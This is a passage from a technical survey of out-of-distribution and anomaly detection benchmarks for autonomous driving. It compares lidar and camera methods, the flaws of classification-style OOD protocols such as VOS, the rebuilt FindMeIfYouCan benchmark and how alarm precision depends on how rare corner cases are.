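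LIDO's 1.1% IoU partly reflects a threshold set to catch nearly every object. A stricter threshold would miss more objects but could raise the IoU considerably. DriveOSS didn't test Relative Energy Learning or Neural Distribution Prior, and none of the models it compared were trained on artificial lumps, so it is unclear whether the large gains on STU would hold on different streets and in different weather.

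### Whether cameras help

DriveOSS compares two lidar networks with versions that also use a camera, each with five ways of scoring anomalies. Adding the camera to Mask4Former-3D lowers AUROC and AP with all five scores. Adding it to LCPS raises AUROC with three scores, which were near or below chance without the camera, and lowers it with the other two. AP stays below 2% in every case. The camera helps with known classes in familiar places, where Mask4Former-3D gains 13.5 points of mIoU, but the same network loses 2.7 points on the test sequences.

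Yan and colleagues conclude that cameras do not consistently help to find unknown objects. The evidence is narrow, because both camera versions use only the front image, while the scored lidar points surround the car. For objects to the side or behind, the image provides at best general context.

ReinSeg uses all eight of STU's cameras and gets a more favourable result. It divides the ground around the car into cells, retrieves relevant features from all the images for each occupied cell, and uses these to adjust LIDO's features. It limits each adjustment to 10% of the length of the original feature vector so that the camera data cannot override the lidar data. On STU's validation set, AP rises from 27.5% to 35.7% and FPR95 falls from 34.9% to 10.6%. The images account for 5.7 points of the AP gain, and adapting LIDO to STU's scans accounts for the rest. Zhang and colleagues also report that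 performance never falls below the lidar-only level when camera images are damaged or missing.

Differences in data and networks could also explain part of the contrast. But ReinSeg at least shows that images can help a lidar system find unknown objects when the images cover the whole scene and their influence is limited.

### From flagged points to boxes

All these methods score individual lidar points, whereas CODA and OpenAD evaluate bounding boxes. One reason point-level results may not carry over to boxes is that some objects contribute far more points than others. A chair five metres away may return 200 points and a bottle at 40 metres only six, so a method can reach a high point-level AP by detecting a few large, close objects.

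STU also has scores for whole objects. Software groups the flagged points into clusters, and a cluster counts as correct if its IoU with a real object, computed over points, exceeds 0.5. Panoptic quality (PQ) combines the number of correct clusters, false clusters and missed objects with how closely the correct clusters match the real objects. The precision figures below are derived from the recall and recognition scores in the papers. All values are percentages on the closed test set.

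| Method | Point-level AP | Objects found | Clusters that are real objects | PQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxLogit | 1.0 | 26.1 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Deep Ensemble | 5.2 | 16.8 | 8 | 8.8 |
| Relative Energy Learning | 10.2 | 34.0 | 7 | 9.7 |
| Neural Distribution Prior | 61.3 | 25.6 | 40 | 25.0 |

Neural Distribution Prior has six times the AP of its predecessor but finds fewer objects. It is more precise, with two in five clusters correct instead of one in 14. RGDB does much better on the validation set, where its point-level AP is 90% and 82% of its clusters are correct. It still finds only 66% of the objects there and misses or badly outlines the rest.

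Jiang and colleagues trained RGDB's two branches separately and let each wrongly flag 0.1% of the normal points. They counted 429 appearances of objects in the validation scans where neither branch flagged any of the object's points. The count includes objects of every size, so some may have had fewer than the five points that the official object score requires.

A good cluster can still produce a poor box. If the laser hits only the front 20 centimetres of a chair 60 centimetres deep, a cluster with all the visible points has a perfect IoU in STU. A tight 3D box around the same points covers a third of the chair's volume, so its IoU is 0.33, below the usual threshold of 0.5. The position of the chair's front is enough for braking, but planning a path around the chair also requires its depth.

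In other cases, a poor anomaly score makes a system look worse than a box test would. In one STU scan, the network confidently labels a chair on the road as "other-vehicle". A detector that made the same mistake could still draw a well-placed box and get credit under class-agnostic matching. Li, Xiang and colleagues show a far more dangerous mistake, in which a closed-set network labels an armchair as road. The anomaly scores don't distinguish between the two mistakes.

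## How these collections differ from classification out-of-distribution splits

Many of the methods now tried on driving data, such as max-softmax and the energy score, were first developed for image classifiers. The usual test for a classifier takes far less work to build than CODA or STU because nobody has to find or stage a rare object.

A classification out-of-distribution (OOD) split combines two existing datasets with different classes. The classifier trains on the first, which is in-distribution (ID), and the held-out images from that dataset serve as the known test items. Every image in the second dataset counts as OOD. A common pair is CIFAR-10, small pictures of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, and SVHN, photographs of house numbers. A classifier trained on CIFAR-10 can only label a house number as one of its ten classes, such as "truck" or "frog". A good OOD method gives the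 house numbers a higher "unknown" score than the animals and vehicles.

*VOS* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used this setup with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution dataset and SVHN and five other datasets, mostly of textures and scenes, as the out-of-distribution data. With one of the paper's two networks, max-softmax reached an average AUROC of 90.9% and the paper's own method reached 94.1%.

The difficulty of a classification out-of-distribution test depends heavily on which dataset supplies the out-of-distribution images. OpenOOD, a widely used suite of these tests, therefore separates "near" from "far" splits. For CIFAR-10, a near split uses CIFAR-100, which has similar small pictures but different classes, and a far split uses SVHN, which contains pictures of house numbers. Near splits are usually harder for a classifier because a leopard from CIFAR-100 looks more like a cat from CIFAR-10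 than a house number does.

Results also depend on scale. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) warns that methods developed on CIFAR may not work as well on ImageNet, which has far more classes, and it encourages tests on individual objects for uses such as driving. *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) uses a common larger set-up, with ImageNet's 50,000 validation images as ID and pictures of wildlife, scenes and textures as OOD. It also uses Pascal VOC, a detection dataset, but only the images with a single labelled object, which leaves 906 test images. This restriction is necessary because the set-up gives each image one label, so it can't handle a street scene that contains both cars and a sofa.

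### The recipe applied to detectors

Du and colleagues adapted classification out-of-distribution (OOD) splits to object detectors. Lee, Park and Kang (2026), in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, still call the resulting benchmark the standard one. The detector trains on either Pascal VOC, whose 20 classes include person, dog, sofa and dining table, or BDD100K, which has ten road classes. The OOD images come from COCO and OpenImages, two large collections of everyday photographs. Du and colleagues say they checked by hand that these images contain no objects from the training classes.

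The detector then runs on both sets of images and discards boxes below a confidence threshold. Every remaining box on a VOC or BDD100K test image counts as known, and every remaining box on a COCO or OpenImages image counts as unknown. The evaluation doesn't compare the boxes with labelled objects, so if a detector trained on BDD100K draws a "car" box around a shadow in a kitchen, the shadow counts as an unknown object and a method gets credit for flagging it.

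Du and colleagues tested their method, virtual outlier synthesis (VOS), this way. VOS models the detector's internal features for each known class as a Gaussian distribution, draws 10,000 samples from it and keeps the least likely one as an artificial outlier. VOS then trains the detector to separate these outliers from real objects. With VOC as ID and COCO as OOD, AUROC rose to 88.7%, from 83.7% for the best earlier method. FPR95, here the share of unknown boxes accepted as known, fell from 56.9% to 47.5%.

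### What the second dataset gives away

A COCO kitchen and a BDD100K street differ in camera, lighting and layout as well as in their objects, so a method can separate known from unknown objects by recognising the kind of picture. Caldarella, Ricci and Aljundi (2023), in *Incremental Object-Based Novelty Detection with Feedback Loop*, argue that existing benchmarks mostly reward this. In their own test, the known and unknown objects come from the same dataset, and the detector trains on a different one. They report that existing methods do much worse on this test. According to Lee and colleagues' summary of that work, the advantage of VOS largely disappears when both kinds of object come from COCO.

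Lee and colleagues looked for the same problem in their own method, PLUM, which measures how far a box's features lie from those of the known classes. For each detected box, they placed a second box of the same size at a random spot in the same image where the detector had found nothing. If a method uses only object features, it can't distinguish one dataset's empty boxes from the other's, so its AUROC on these boxes should be 50%. PLUM stayed within 6 points of that in three of the four dataset pairings, but reached 73.5% with VOC against OpenImages. Its AUROC on real detections in that pairing is 94.5%, probably in part because of the surrounding image, but the size of that contribution can't be calculated from these two figures.

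Boxes also vary in ways that whole images in a classification test don't. Lee and colleagues set a single threshold to flag 5% of the known objects in BDD100K, then grouped the boxes by size and by whether they touched the image border. The share of known objects flagged ranged from 0% to 37% across groups and was highest for small boxes and boxes at the border. In traffic, a box at the border is often a vehicle passing alongside, so a method with an acceptable average rate could still keep flagging ordinary cars. PLUM compares each box only with known boxes of similar size and border contact, which narrows the range to between 2.6% and 5.8%.

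In *FindMeIfYouCan*, Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) found more basic faults. Despite the manual check, the OOD images contain training classes. People or parts of people appear in 106 images, dining tables in 142, and other known classes in four. Some of the tables were missed because the annotations cover the food and cutlery but not the table. When a detector trained on VOC correctly boxes such a table, the protocol counts the box as unknown, so a method that accepts it loses points.

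Many OOD images also don't affect the result, because AUROC and FPR95 leave out objects without a box. A Faster R-CNN detector trained on BDD100K returned no box on 45% of the COCO images and 59% of the OpenImages images.

### Counting the objects that the detector ignores

To rebuild the benchmark, Montoya and colleagues removed images with known classes, first by label and then by inspecting the rest. For detectors trained on VOC, they sorted the remaining images into a *near* split, with objects that resemble a VOC class, and a *far* split. The near split includes zebras (similar to horses), foxes (dogs), beds (sofas) and laptops (televisions). The two splits contain 4,199 images, including newly added ones.

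For detectors trained on BDD100K, the *farther* set is the 3,568 images that remained after removing only those with people. These images are less similar to BDD100K, as measured by the image-text model CLIP, than the near and far images are to VOC. CLIP similarity reflects style as well as content, so "farther" partly means that the images don't show a street.

The new benchmark also uses the labels of the unknown objects. A box matches an object if their IoU is at least 0.5, so each unknown object has one of three outcomes. It is *found* if a box matches it and the method flags the box as unknown, *mistaken* if a box matches it but keeps a known label, and *ignored* if no box matches it. With $F$, $M$ and $I$ as the numbers of objects in these groups, the two main metrics are

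$$\text{unknown recall} = \frac{F}{F+M+I}, \qquad \text{normalised open-set error} = \frac{M}{F+M+I}.$$

*Unknown precision* is the share of flagged boxes that match a labelled unknown object. The table shows selected results, in percent, for Faster R-CNN trained on BDD100K and tested on the farther COCO images. The last column gives the percentage that the two metrics don't cover.

| Method | AUROC | FPR95 | Found | Mistaken | Ignored |
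|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaRD | 96.6 | 15.8 | 4.2 | 0.7 | 95.1 |
| ViM | 91.4 | 39.3 | 3.9 | 1.1 | 95.0 |
| DDU | 90.8 | 41.6 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 94.8 |
| VOS | 84.8 | 49.1 | 4.7 | 1.8 | 93.5 |
| Max-softmax | 80.0 | 77.7 | 1.9 | 3.3 | 94.8 |
| Energy | 72.4 | 64.4 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 95.0 |

LaRD and DDU use the detector's internal features, max-softmax and energy use its class outputs, and ViM uses both.

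The ranking changes considerably when methods are compared by the share of unknown objects they find instead of by AUROC. DDU beats VOS by 6 points of AUROC but finds fewer than half as many unknown objects. Some of VOS's lead in objects found comes from its retrained detector, which boxes slightly more of them. DDU and energy use the same detector, so this difference doesn't affect their comparison. DDU leads energy by 18 points of AUROC but finds only 2.0% of the unknown objects, while energy finds 3.0%.

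A likely reason is that most of the boxes on these pictures lie on no labelled object. Unknown precision is only about 20% for both methods, so AUROC mainly reflects how they treat boxes around shadows, backgrounds and parts of things. (Some of those boxes may surround real objects that COCO's annotators didn't label.)

The last column matters more than the differences between methods. The problem remains largely unsolved despite LaRD's AUROC of 96.6%, because the detector misses about 95% of the unknown objects and no scoring method can flag an object without a box. A perfect scoring method would raise the share found from 4.2% to only about 5%. More progress would have to come from the detector, for instance by lowering its confidence threshold, as Montoya and colleagues suggest.

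In classification, unknown objects are usually easier to detect when they are less like the training classes, but the new splits also reverse this result. With the energy score on Faster R-CNN, the share of unknown COCO objects found falls from 24.8% on the near split to 9.9% on the far split and 3.0% on the farther one. The share mistaken for known objects also falls, from 16.0% to 9.8% and 2.0%. A detector trained on horses tends to box a zebra, which the method can then flag as unknown or mistake for a horse. An object that resembles nothing in training usually gets no box. CODA's results fit this pattern, since detectors did better on the parts with trailers and buses than on the part with cones and bollards.

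AUROC alone can hide the pattern. LaRD's AUROC rises from 73.8% on the near split to 96.6% on the farther one, while the share of objects LaRD detects stays at about 4%.

The older metrics, AUROC and FPR95, still have some value. Across all the methods and detectors that Montoya and colleagues tested, they correlated moderately with most of the new metrics (0.56 to 0.70 in absolute value), though neither correlated with unknown precision. They also don't depend on complete labels. *FindMeIfYouCan* keeps one weakness of the older protocol. Its OOD images contain no known classes, so it can't test whether a method flags a sofa and still accepts the car next to it.

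### The two ways of building a test, decision by decision

The table compares the classification recipe and its detection version with the driving collections.

| Decision | Classification split | VOS protocol | Driving collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| What has a label | The whole image | The whole image, and every box inherits its label | Individual objects, with boxes or labelled lidar points |
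| Do known and unknown objects share an image? | No | No, apart from mistakes | Usually |
| Who decides what is novel, and relative to what? | The choice of datasets, relative to the training classes | The same, with a check by hand | The builders, relative to a fixed class list (CODA), each detector's training classes (OpenAD) or the training scans (STU) |
| Does danger count? | No | No | Yes in CODA, OpenAD and STU. In SearchAD it influenced the choice of classes, but an object's position doesn't matter |
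| How frequent are unknowns? | It depends on the sizes of the two datasets | It depends on the two datasets and on how many boxes the detector draws | Every image has one in CODA, while SearchAD keeps the frequencies of its source datasets |
| Do missed objects lower the score? | There are none, because every image gets a score | No | Yes in CODA and OpenAD, no in the nuScenes OOD benchmark |

Kösel and colleagues criticise the image protocols for separating known and unknown objects, which appear together in real scenes. Mixing them also makes the test fairer. When a chair and a parked car appear in the same lidar scan, the sensor, weather and street are the same for both, so a method can't tell them apart by recognising the dataset. It can still use other shortcuts, such as an object's position in the lane, but these are at least related to driving.

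Whether an object is novel depends on what the detector was trained on. A COCO picture of a dog is a valid unknown for a BDD100K detector but not for a VOC detector, which was trained on dogs. The classification recipe handles this well because the builder chooses the out-of-distribution dataset after looking at the training dataset. OpenAD's division into seen and unseen classes also adapts to the detector, but CODA's list of novel classes is fixed, so buses count as novel even for a detector trained to find them.

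Nekrasov and colleagues define an anomaly as an object that is absent from the training data and could endanger the vehicle and its passengers, especially one on the driving surface. A house number, which is unknown to a CIFAR-10 classifier, meets only the first condition. Requiring danger makes a test more useful for driving but complicates the counting of false alarms. If a method flags an unfamiliar statue on the pavement, it has correctly recognised something new, but the vehicle doesn't need to react. Under the VOS protocol, the flag would count as correct, while a driving benchmark might penalise it or leave it out of the score.

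A detector can fail to draw a box around an object. Out-of-distribution (OOD) tests for classifiers have no equivalent failure, because a classifier gives every image a score. Detection research inherited classification metrics that can't measure missed objects. A benchmark that mixes known and unknown objects in one scene can still leave missed objects out of its evaluation, as the nuScenes OOD benchmark does.

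### Must an unknown object be absent from the training images?

"Unknown" can mean that an object's class has no label in the training data, or that no such object appears in the training images at all. Nekrasov and colleagues suspect that CODA's cones and barriers also appear in training images, but this matters only under the second, stricter meaning.

In CODA2022, the enlarged version of CODA, 4,167 of the 4,884 validation images are listed as coming from SODA10M. Many detectors tested on CODA train on other SODA10M images, which show the same kinds of streets. SODA10M has no class for cones, so these detectors have almost certainly seen unlabeled cones during training.

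The argument for accepting the overlap is that a detector without a "cone" class has no correct label for a cone, however many cones it has seen. That is enough for an open-set test, and Nekrasov and colleagues also accept CODA for that purpose. The overlap is also realistic, because a manufacturer's own recordings contain unlabelled objects too.

Overlap between the training images and the test objects can make a test harder or easier, depending on the detector. A closed-set detector may have learned to suppress unlabelled cones, whereas an open-set detector such as ORE, which trains on unlabelled regions, may have learned to flag them. The two detectors can therefore reach the same recall on CODA for opposite reasons, and that recall doesn't predict how well either would find an object absent from its training images, such as a mattress.

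Experiments by Du and colleagues suggest that unlabelled regions are poor training material for recognising new objects. Using such regions from the VOC training images as outliers gave an AUROC of at most 77.3% on COCO, compared with 88.7% for VOS's artificial outliers. Training on real outliers from OpenImages gave 90.2%, only slightly better than the artificial ones. These scores come from the flawed two-dataset protocol, but they support the doubts of Nekrasov and colleagues about methods that depend on unknown objects being present in training.

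Pretraining makes the strict meaning hard to satisfy. Montoya and colleagues tested RT-DETR, which was trained on COCO before they fine-tuned it on VOC or BDD100K, so it had learned to detect zebras and laptops by name before these became "unknown". After fine-tuning on BDD100K, it found up to 25% of the farther COCO objects, while the other detectors found no more than 6%. Its training on COCO is an obvious possible reason for the gap, although RT-DETR also differs in design. The same concern applies to any detector that starts from a model trained on a large image collection. This includes such detectors when they are tested on STU, whose builders compared their objects with two lidar datasets.

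STU is the better test of how a system handles an object it has never seen, provided that the system's pretraining data don't contain the object either. CODA tests whether a system finds obstacles that annotators didn't label in its training data. A low score on CODA is weak evidence about how the system handles objects it has never seen, because most of CODA's objects are ordinary roadworks equipment.

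### How often an alarm is right

How often unknown objects appear has the largest effect on whether an alarm is useful. Suppose an alarm checks each whole camera image for a corner case, catching 90% of the images that contain one and wrongly flagging 5% of those that don't. Suppose also that one image in 1,000 contains a corner case.

Among 100,000 images, 100 contain a corner case, and the alarm catches 90 of them. It also goes off for 5% of the other 99,900, or 4,995 images. The share of alarms that are right is

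$$\frac{90}{90 + 4{,}995} \approx 1.8\%.$$

ONCE stores two images per second. At that rate, a false alarm would occur every ten seconds on average, which is too often for a vehicle to brake each time. The alarm might still help with searching recordings, because an annotator would have to look at about 5,000 images instead of 100,000 to find 90 of the 100 corner cases.

The assumed frequency is plausible for a single kind of object, since each of the 30 rarest classes that Embacher and colleagues chose appears in less than 0.1% of SearchAD's training and validation images. An alarm for any rare object would be right more often, because the rare classes together appear in more images than any one of them does. The same alarm would be right 15% of the time if one image in 100 contained a corner case, and 95% of the time if half of the images did.

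CODA can't be used to measure any of this because every image in it contains a corner case. An alarm that went off for every image would have perfect recall and perfect precision on CODA, since there are no ordinary images to get wrong. The classification recipe is better for this because its ID images show how often a method raises a false alarm. One can then calculate the precision for any assumed frequency, as above, although the false-alarm rate may be different on the roads where the vehicle drives.

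If one image in 1,000 contains a corner case, the hypothetical alarm could go off wrongly on only about 0.09% of ordinary images for half of its alarms to be right. Showing with 95% confidence that it meets this limit would take about 3,300 independent ordinary images without a single false alarm. Consecutive video frames are too similar to count as independent, so the images would have to come from thousands of different scenes.
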